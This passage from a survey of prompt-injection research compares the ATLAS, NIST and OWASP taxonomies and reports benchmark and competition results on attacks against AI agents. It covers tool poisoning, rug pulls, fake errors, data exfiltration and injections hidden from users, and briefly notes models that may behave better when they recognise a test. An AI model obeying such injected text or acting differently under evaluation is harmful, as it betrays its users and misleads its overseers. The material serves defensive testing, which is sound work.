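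ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level based on how strong the evidence is for its use. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in research, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Above it are "demonstrated" and then "realized", which means that real attackers have used the technique. These levels are probably ATLAS's best feature for judging a threat, because readers can filter out anything known only from research, whereas the survey by Ferrag and colleagues puts conjectures and proven attacks on agents in the same table.

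In September 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics and 101 techniques, according to a copy of the data from MITRE ATLAS (2026). EC-Council, which sells security training, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies, and its higher technique total probably includes sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis worked from the August 2026 release. Any such count needs a release date because MITRE now publishes every month. The increase partly reflects MITRE and its contributors catching up with agents, so it doesn't measure how fast attackers invent methods.

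MITRE's analysts used the ATLAS matrix to study several incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human supervision. They mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for techniques that the attackers used repeatedly (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one of these "chokepoints" could interrupt several kinds of attack at once. A ranked list can't support this analysis because it doesn't record the order of the steps in an attack. Software teams also use ATLAS when planning a system. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

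### NIST AI 100-2

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* covers attacks on machine learning in general, including prompt injection. It classifies attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve and what they can observe or control. It doesn't rank them or follow an attack through its stages. Damianakis and Psounis still cited the March 2025 edition as current in October 2026.

Direct and indirect injection differ in what the attacker is able to do. NIST's definitions of the two, as summarised in IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, are close to the usual ones. Someone who sends a hostile email to an assistant's user can't type to the assistant but can put text where it will read it, with the objective of obtaining private information. A poisoned web page written to steal the same information would be classified the same way.

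This is enough to define which attacks a contract or policy covers. It helps a tester much less, because it leaves out most of what the attacker might write. Damianakis and Psounis found that neither NIST nor OWASP has a category for structural spoofing, in which injected text imitates a more trusted source, although ATLAS does.

The three organisations all use the term "prompt injection" but define its scope differently. MITRE limits it to something an adversary does, while OWASP also includes an ordinary user's input that happens to make a model misbehave. An accident could therefore count as prompt injection in a report based on OWASP's definition but not in one based on MITRE's ATLAS.

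### Longer lists from practitioners

Security practitioners publish longer catalogues. The Arcanum taxonomy, made for people who test systems by attacking them, grew from 107 to 172 nodes in one release in 2026. The additions include 41 techniques, 12 ways of evading filters and 9 attacker goals, according to Executive Offense, the newsletter of the taxonomy's author. The same issue promoted the companies Netskope and Tines. CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* advertises a poster with more than 185 named techniques. CrowdStrike sells security products, which a long list of threats helps to market.

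Some of this growth comes from dividing attacks more finely. Arcanum has separate techniques for flooding a model with invented example exchanges, forging earlier turns of a conversation and supplying fake reasoning. PIAtlas treats all of these as one technique, fabricated dialogue. Arcanum also includes entries that PIAtlas excludes on principle, such as the rug pull. A node can be a goal or an entry point as well as a technique, so the count of 172 nodes overstates the number of attacks. The growth shows that practitioners are naming more things, but it is weak evidence of how many new mechanisms they have found.

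The long lists are still useful to testers who need varied examples, because named forms help them more than one broad heading does. Arcanum accepts contributions from users, and most of its entries give the corresponding names in OWASP, ATLAS or NIST documents.

### Identifiers and broad entries

Shared identifiers let people compare findings without comparing long descriptions. A tester can put AML.T0051 in a report, and the client can look it up. Arcanum's codes are also stable, so sorting its entries alphabetically did not break earlier citations. OWASP's codes are less stable because each number is the entry's rank, which can change between editions. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Respan advises testers to record the edition with every finding, since a reader who looks up a bare "LLM06" from an old audit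 could now find the wrong risk.

Regular revision lets OWASP broaden entries that were too narrow. In 2025 it listed the leaking of system prompts as a risk. The 2026 entry covers everything an application puts in the model's context but hides from the user, including tool schemas and retrieved policies. According to SC Media, whose summary OWASP helped to produce, developers should assume that outsiders can discover this material and keep passwords and access tokens out of it. The older wording could have led a team to protect the system prompt but overlook credentials stored elsewhere in the context.

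Broad entries are harder to defend against because they group attacks that need different defences. LLM01, for example, includes an instruction in an email, one hidden in an image and one saved to an agent's memory. A filter that reads only text may miss the instruction in the image. The saved instruction stays until someone finds and deletes it, so the team needs a way to inspect the memory, but this does not stop new hostile emails. Shen and colleagues built MCP-38 partly because they found lists like these too coarse for protocol threats.

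Elsewhere, OWASP separates attacks when their remedies differ. For example, its Vector and Embedding Weaknesses entry covers faults in the similarity search that selects documents for a model. Many attacks that exploit these faults work even when the selected text contains no instructions, and the controls belong in the search system. By the same reasoning, the LLM list could have a separate entry for injections that persist in memory. ASI06 in the agentic list is roughly such an entry.

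The case for keeping LLM01 broad depends on whether a team plans to contain attacks or test for them. OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage when someone does fool it. An assistant that can't email strangers can't send them the notes, whether the instruction came from a message, an image or a memory. The differences within LLM01 therefore matter fairly little for containment, but they matter a great deal for testing, because a team could try a few hostile chat messages and record LLM01 as passed without checking what its agent does with an image or a saved note.

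## Controlled tests of catalogued attacks

To find out which catalogued attacks work, researchers run them against an agent under fixed conditions. They give the agent ordinary tasks, insert each attack the same way every time, and check whether the attacker got what they wanted. A success shows that this type of attack works on this system, but not how often anyone uses it outside a laboratory. A failure is weaker evidence, because a different wording might have worked.

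### The first benchmarks for agents

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, contains 1,054 cases of indirect injection. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that InjecAgent's developers tested 30 models and that attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. It also notes that the benchmark uses a single route for every attack and judges the model's response rather than everything the agent does next.

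AgentDojo, from the same year, runs the agent through a whole task in one of four settings (banking, Slack, travel and office work), then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the attack succeeded. For example, an attack in the banking setting might count as successful only if the password has changed. Researchers still use AgentDojo to test new models.

Agent Security Bench covers more types of attack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the five ways described earlier of joining an injected instruction to other text, each as both a direct and an indirect injection. They also tested attacks on the agent's memory and on its system prompt. The tests covered 13 models, ten agents for fields such as finance and e-commerce, and 400 malicious tools. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's tool.

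| Attack | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 72.7% | 25.2% to 98.4% |
| Indirect injection | 27.6% | 4.8% to 62.5% |
| Memory poisoning | 7.9% | 1.9% to 25.7% |
| Backdoor in the system prompt | 42.1% | 4.8% to 100% |
| Direct, indirect and memory together | 84.3% | 40.8% to 100% |

The gap between direct and indirect injection exists partly because models are supposed to obey the user's message, and the direct tests put the attacker's text there. Some of the 72.7% may therefore reflect models doing what their user appeared to ask.

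Many of the agents also performed poorly when they were not under attack. The agents completed 29.5% of their ordinary tasks on average, and the one built on Mixtral-8x7B completed none. Mixtral also had the lowest average attack success rate, 19.0%, but this is little evidence of security in an agent that completed no ordinary tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore multiply the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on this measure, at 43.6%, because it completed every ordinary task, even though it had the third-highest attack success rate.

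### Seventeen attacks on three MCP platforms

Later benchmarks test attacks on MCP specifically. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) defined what a secure client, protocol, server and host must each do. They treated any violation as an attack, which gave them 17 types on four surfaces. They ran each type 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and on the code editor Cursor.

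Nine of the 17 types succeeded in every run on all three platforms:

- tool poisoning, data exfiltration, and the squatting of tool names and server names;
- interception of messages, and rebinding, which abuses internet addressing to reach a private server;
- inconsistent schemas, insecure settings, and a client with a known flaw.

The results for the other eight varied.

| Attack type | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
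|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Misuse of a tool by a confused model | 0% | 73.3% | 40% |
| Overlapping slash commands | Not applicable | Not applicable | 100% |
| Tool shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Rug pull | 93.3% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Sandbox escape | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Vulnerable server | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

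The perfect scores are less alarming than they look. Several of these attacks exploit ordinary software faults, which behave the same way on every run, so repeating them 15 times adds almost no information. In the vulnerable client test, the researchers installed a program with a published CVE and confirmed that it had the flaw. The interception tests assume that the attacker can already get between client and server, which is often the hard part. Tool poisoning is more worrying because it succeeded every time even though it depends on how a model responds.

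The 0% success rates also need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues recorded refusals separately from technical failures, such as a missing file. Claude Desktop refused all 15 prompt injections, so its 0% is evidence of resistance. OpenAI's 0% for indirect injection came with no refusals, so every run failed for some other reason. With only 15 runs, an attack that works 18% of the time would still fail every time in about one in 20 such tests.

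### A toolkit with 31 types

*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 31 types of attack into four groups. Fifteen are direct tool injections, in which the attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. Three are indirect and arrive through web pages, software projects or a tool's output. Seven come from malicious users, and six, such as jailbreaks, exploit weaknesses that any language model has. The researchers ran 27 of the 31 types ten times each.

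Six types of attack worked every time, including adding, changing and reading files, and replacing a legitimate tool with a malicious one. The lowest success rate was 30%, for an attack that needs two tools to work together. Jailbreaks succeeded 40% of the time, and attempts to run an attacker's code succeeded 70% of the time. The agent could read and modify files without asking but needed the user's approval to delete files or run code. This probably explains part of the difference, although approval helps only if the user reads what they are approving.

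Guo and colleagues don't say which agent or model they attacked. This makes their rates hard to compare with anyone else's, since other studies find large differences between models.

They also combine four measures into a single "efficacy" score: success rate, risk level, how long the damage lasts and how hard the attack is. The score is a poor guide to what to fix first. Reading secret files worked ten times out of ten and scored 3.85, while confusing the agent with ambiguous tool descriptions worked five times out of ten and scored 6.91. Both attacks have the same risk level and difficulty, so the second scores higher only because its consequences are classed as lasting and those of stolen files as immediate, although a stolen access token can do damage for months. Each measure's weight depends on how it varies within this list of attacks, so adding or removing a few entries would change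 every score.

### Two thousand cases on ten models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the three MCP tests, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They altered working tools to make 405 malicious ones, then combined these with 65 user tasks and six malicious tasks to produce about 2,000 cases. They judged whether an attack had worked by its effects in the agent's workspace, such as a changed file. The average success rate across 12 types of attack and ten models was 40.4%.

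The results for four of the types show how widely attacks vary around that average. An attacker can put an instruction in a tool's description, or have the tool return a message that pretends to come from the user. The tool can also return a fake error that the agent must supposedly fix by doing something harmful. In the fourth type, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call an out-of-scope parameter, the tool asks for information it doesn't need, such as the name of the model.

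| Model | Tool description | Fake user message | Fake error | Unneeded information | Average of all 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 98.8% | 37.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 93.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% | 92.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 95.0% | 58.6% |
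| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 35.1% | 19.0% | 46.3% | 19.7% |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a tool's response but followed those in a tool's description nearly half the time. The benchmark places tool descriptions in the system prompt, which outranks tool results, so a model that has learned to rank its sources would be expected to behave this way. GPT-4o-mini shows the reverse pattern, so a team that tested only one of these routes could easily pick the wrong model for its product.

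Zhang, Li and colleagues say that combining attacks makes them more effective. Their table supports this for the two combinations that pair a poisoned description with a deceptive response. The other five combinations each did worse than at least one of their parts that the benchmark tested alone. Each extra step gives the attack another chance to fail. A fake error worked 39.2% of the time by itself, but 14.6% when the agent first had to pick a malicious tool with a similar name.

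They also found that more capable models were generally easier to attack, because the malicious tasks require competent use of tools. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models tested, but it completed only 34.1% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 84.3% for GPT-5.

### Where the MCP tests agree

The three studies use different names and different lists, so any comparison has to match the nearest entries.

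| Kind of attack | MCPSecBench, three platforms | MCPXKIT, one unnamed agent | MCP Security Bench, average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking data through a tool | 100% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Instructions in a tool's description | 100% | 70% to 100% | 20.2% |
| Replacing a legitimate tool | 100% | 50% to 100% | 14.6% to 42.5%, with a second attack |
| Rug pull | 73.3% to 93.3% | 80% | Not tested |
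| Shadowing | 6.7% to 53.3% | 80% | Not tested |
| Instructions in retrieved content | 0% to 33.3% | 80% | 20.0% |

In all three studies, agents readily gave data to a tool that requested it. This type of attack was the most successful in MCP Security Bench and had perfect scores in the other two. Agents have no obvious reason to be suspicious, since supplying values to tools is their normal work. Rug pulls usually succeeded in the two studies that tested them.

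Text from a malicious tool also seems to be more dangerous than text that a benign tool retrieves. In MCP Security Bench, fake user messages and fake errors succeeded about twice as often as instructions planted in retrieved data. Guo and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The evidence on retrieved data is limited, though. In MCP Security Bench, the success rate of these attacks is a multiple of 5% for every model, which suggests only about 20 cases per model.

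The results differ most clearly for tool poisoning, which places malicious instructions in tool descriptions. These attacks always succeeded in MCPSecBench but succeeded only 20.2% of the time in MCP Security Bench. The gap is partly due to the models tested, since MCP Security Bench included several small open models that almost never followed such instructions. But even against Claude 4 Sonnet, the most vulnerable model there, the attacks succeeded only 66.9% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from what the instructions requested, since a model may refuse to shut down a program unrelated to its task but still agree to something that looks routine. These tests show that tool poisoning works, but they don't support a single estimate of how often.

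Two of the studies also tested MCIP, a defence that uses a trained model to look for risky behaviour in tool calls. In MCP Security Bench, it cut the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.5% to 48.9%. Yang and colleagues report that it stopped 17.9% of attacks across the 11 types they tried, but roughly doubled the cost of a test on Claude Desktop and quadrupled it on Cursor.

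### Coding editors

AIShellJack tests whether a coding editor will run an attacker's commands. Liu and colleagues built 314 payloads covering 70 ATT&CK techniques, using an open library of commands that security teams use to check their detection software. They put each payload in a rules file, opened one of five real projects and asked the editor to refactor the code. The main tests used Cursor in its automatic mode.

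| Attacker's goal | Payloads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 3 | 93.3% |
| Discovery | 56 | 91.1% |
| Impact | 20 | 83.0% |
| Command and control | 17 | 80.0% |
| Collection | 20 | 77.0% |
| Execution | 30 | 75.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 38 | 71.5% |
| Credential access | 39 | 68.2% |
| Defence evasion | 113 | 67.6% |
| Persistence | 37 | 62.7% |
| Exfiltration | 9 | 55.6% |

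The highest and lowest rates are based on only three and nine payloads. The rate for discovery, which means exploring the system, is much more reliable. Exploring resembles normal programming work, which may be why the editors rarely refused to do it.

A program judged the results and could count an attack as successful when only a fifth of the expected command matched. This lenient rule seems to have caused few errors. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the program 99.1% of the time. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action.

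Liu and colleagues then varied the wording around 20 of the payloads while keeping the malicious instructions the same. The number that succeeded ranged from 0 to 19, depending on the wording. Changing the user's request made little difference. A test that uses only one template can therefore badly understate a system's weakness if that template is ineffective.

The team tested software from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (May 2026) still repeats the team's overall range of 41% to 84% for the same versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

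### Personal agents

Wei and colleagues tested agents that manage a person's files, email and web browsing. In their 120 cases, which cover five professions, the injected text arrives through a skill file, an email or a web page. Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns, and the agent encounters the injected text only after more than 40 turns of ordinary work. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority result.

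| Model, in OpenClaw | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

All five models were most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages, which matches how much agents usually trust each route. Results also varied by the kind of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the relevant cases but never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each of those in at least 60%.

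These rates are much higher than in most tests of similar models, partly because Wei and colleagues kept revising their attacks against leading models while building the benchmark. The long conversations may also have made the injected text harder to spot.

Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent programs, Nanobot and NemoClaw, where the overall rate rose to 48.6% and 45.8%. They conclude that safety depends on the program as well as the model. This is very plausible, and the differences between hosts in MCPSecBench also suggest it, but with 120 cases a gap of eight or nine points could be due to chance.

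### One attempt and many attempts

How much extra attempts raise a success rate depends on whether the successes are spread evenly over the scenarios. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt works in scenario $i$. If the attempts are independent, the share of $n$ scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose a tester has 100 scenarios and finds that 2% of single attempts succeed. If every scenario has the same 2% chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will succeed in $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of them. If instead four scenarios each have a 50% chance and the other 96 are safe, single attempts still succeed 2% of the time, but 100 attempts at each will succeed in only 4% of the scenarios. The developer then has four specific vulnerabilities to fix, whereas in the first case an attacker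 who keeps trying will eventually succeed in every scenario.

Real systems fall in between. SuperAlign quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model. Without extra safeguards, attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, so about a fifth of the scenarios withstood every attempt. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt and virtually 100% long before the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. When the same model worked as a coding agent with a restricted set of tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

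The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. The rate for a single attempt matters to someone who sends one hostile email to each of a million people, while the rate for 200 attempts matters to someone who wants one company's secrets and can keep trying unnoticed.

In a VentureBeat comparison of three developers, only one reported attack success rates over 1 to 200 attempts. Published figures can also be ambiguous. Citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, the company blog Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on the model in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of all attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, attackers could have succeeded at least once in up to 56% of the scenarios.

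### Models of late 2026

Developers' own tests show large improvements. Claude Opus 5 let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that resistance to injection improved more than anything else in its safety tests of agents. The browser result doesn't prove immunity, because even if about 2% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would occasionally contain none of them.

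OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, trained with rewards for finding attacks that work. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate for indirect attacks was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The sibling models Terra and Luna had similar rates on indirect attacks, 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic notes that these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

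Independent tests of the same generation of models are less reassuring. Gong and colleagues also ran their comparison of unrelated and plausible targets, described in the first section, on agents in AgentDojo. The table gives the success rate for one attempt, then for three.

| Model | Unrelated target | Plausible wrong action | Harmful action close to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% / 1.5% | 3.4% / 7.5% | 1.4% / 2.8% |
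| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 10.9% | 2.1% / 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% / 1.5% | 6.2% / 16.4% | 3.5% / 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% / 1.6% | 9.6% / 21.5% | 2.2% / 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% / 4.4% | 13.1% / 27.6% | 5.7% / 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% / 5.9% | 16.4% / 32.2% | 4.2% / 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% / 2.3% | 13.7% / 32.4% | 2.1% / 5.7% |

The seven models were almost equally vulnerable on unrelated targets, which most earlier benchmarks use. On plausible wrong actions, GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 5. A single attempt to make GPT-5.6 Sol take a plausible wrong action succeeded 13.7% of the time, compared with 3.77% in OpenAI's own indirect tests. The choice of target made up for an attacker that was in most ways weaker than OpenAI's, since Gong and colleagues used instructions with no special wording and never adapted them to a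 model.

Some of the extra successes are minor. Scheduling a payment for the wrong day counts as a plausible wrong action, but it usually does less damage than changing the user's password, one of the unrelated targets. The tests of success also differ. An attack with a plausible target succeeds if the agent makes a matching tool call, whereas one with an unrelated target must change the simulated environment.

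The models rank differently on different sets of tasks. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, Gemini 3.7 Flash was misled least often, at 9.6% within three attempts, compared with 19.2% for Claude Opus 5. For harmful targets, the two were nearly level, at 4.3% and 4.1%. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks include useful instructions from third parties, attacks seeking plausible wrong actions succeeded within three attempts 16.5% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 43.4% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent can't pass AgentDyn by ignoring everything it reads, so its figures may be more realistic for open-ended work.

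Gong and colleagues fixed all their attacks in advance, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences that do well against fixed attacks generally do worse against adaptive ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The card lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as one reason for caution. If a model can recognise a staged injection as a test, it may behave better in the test than it would with a real mailbox.

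## Attack collections and public competitions

Researchers finalized many of the attacks in the last section before they began testing. In a public competition, hundreds of people try to break the same system for prize money and revise each attempt after seeing how the last one failed. CAISI, a centre at NIST that tests AI systems, considers such contests a unique way to find out how well today's models resist attack. The contests also produce large numbers of attack texts, which researchers can sort by technique or try on other models.

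### An email assistant with five defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) reports a competition built around a simulated email assistant. Each participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise the inbox or answer a question about it. The email succeeded if it made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it. Participants couldn't see the assistant's reply. They learned only whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a defence had flagged it, whether the assistant had used its sending tool, and whether the recipient and content were right.

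There were four levels. The assistant read two emails in the first and ten in the second. In the other two, a search picked the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email also had to match the user's topic. The last level required the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. Each level ran on two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, with five settings for the defences, which makes 40 combinations. Four of the settings used one defence each:

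- spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them;
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product that classifies text as an injection or not;
- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails, to see whether it has drifted from the user's task;
- an LLM judge, a second model that reads the emails and looks for injections.

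The fifth setting combined them all. The organisers told participants how each defence worked and did not penalise failed attempts.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked earlier attacks and their paraphrases, and held a second phase in March and April. Altogether, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct.

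Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. About 180,000 emails reached the assistant unflagged, but only 7,200 of these triggered the sending tool, and only 3,000 made it send the right content to the right address. The defences flagged another 183,000 emails, including 21,400 that would otherwise have succeeded, so the defences stopped most of the emails that could have done harm.

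The flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time and the unflagged ones 4% of the time. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this to mean that making an email harder to detect also makes it less effective. This is plausible, but the gap probably has other causes too. Some participants sent harmless text just to probe a detector, and every email in the spotlighting setting counted as undetected because spotlighting doesn't flag anything.

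The share of submissions that succeed is a poor way to compare defences, because a team might make hundreds of attempts against one defence and then reuse the successful email against others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually beat each defence.

| Defence | Teams that beat it (level 4, GPT-4o-mini) | Average attempts before a team's first success | False alarms on ordinary emails |
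|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Does not flag emails |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% to 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not reported | 10.0% |

In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini, which is impressive because the attackers knew what they were facing. But the combination wrongly flagged a tenth of a sample of 1,000 real business emails from the energy company Enron, which Abdelnabi and colleagues say would be too many for a deployed product. They changed several defences at once between the phases, so the results don't show which change helped.

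### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

In the email example that opened the first section, the assistant's summary did not mention the notes it had sent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that made this kind of concealment part of the task. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with a $40,000 prize fund. Unlike LLMail-Inject, it tested the models alone, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters.

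Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents calling tools, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, and the participant filled in one passage that the agent was about to read, such as a product review or a code comment. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For example, the participant might have to get an agent sorting emails to mark an urgent one as read, so that its user missed a deadline.

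A program checked whether the agent had taken the action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it revealed the injection. Both checks were used in 32 scenarios. Seven used only the action check, so a success there doesn't show that the user would have been deceived.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-use agents, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents.

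Requiring concealment lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the concealment check in only about 53% of those cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 24%. A user who read the agent's replies carefully would therefore have had some chance of noticing many of the attacks.

Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on the paper, and its models performed best. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because participants saw the models under random names and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect the skills and habits of a small group.

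The rates are hard to translate into risk. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which makes the task easier than a real attack. But the rates count every attempt, including early drafts and attempts that nobody submitted for judging, which makes the models look safer than they would against a finished attack. The models also date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and a further contest targets complete agent products.

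The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts with 27 strategies, about four per attempt. Fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation had the lowest, at 1.6%. The rate was between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27 strategies, whereas the most vulnerable model had 17 times the rate of the least vulnerable. However, combining strategies within one attempt blurs the differences between them, so the ranking is weak evidence about any single strategy.

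### How far attacks carry over

To test whether attacks that work on one model also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each one once on every model that could handle it. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. On Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, they succeeded 16% of the time, much less often than on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

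These figures include attacks that had already succeeded against the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 67 times, and at least a third of those failures came from rerunning the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against it. Its failure rate on the other attacks was therefore lower than 2.5%.

Attacks carried over much better from robust models to less robust ones than the other way. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to beat a robust model, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

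A simpler explanation for some of this is that participants could switch models freely, so someone may have developed an attack on an easy model and then improved it until it beat a hard one. Such an attack would naturally work on the easy model too. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse may inflate the figures. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models in Gray Swan's contests. In one of those contests, held in spring 2025, 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

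Attacks from LLMail-Inject also worked on models that were not in the competition. Without detectors, and counting any unauthorised use of the sending tool as a success, they worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta-SecAlign-70B and 23% on GPT-5. Meta-SecAlign-70B lets through fewer than 5% of attacks on AgentDojo, so a model can resist most attacks on a benchmark with a few fixed templates and still be quite vulnerable to text written by people.

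Some attacks also worked on different tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues put the emails into a simple coding agent, where the attacks worked on GPT-4o 37% of the time. After a language model reworded the emails to request other actions, they succeeded 28% of the time at uploading a file and 45% of the time at deleting calendar entries.

In the Gray Swan competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks telling the agent that it was inside a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a blog post about a contest the company ran with UC Berkeley, similarly reports that many of the 1,433 winning attacks were not specific to one kind of agent. Testers can therefore try an attack that worked on one agent against the others they are responsible for.

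### Twenty datasets in one corpus

Damianakis and Psounis combined public attack texts into a single collection, PICorpus, to study how people build injections. They kept the twenty datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 that anyone could download, that used the MIT licence and that had some form of label. These contained 868,374 records, but nearly half were exact duplicates. Removing them left 444,498 distinct attack instructions.

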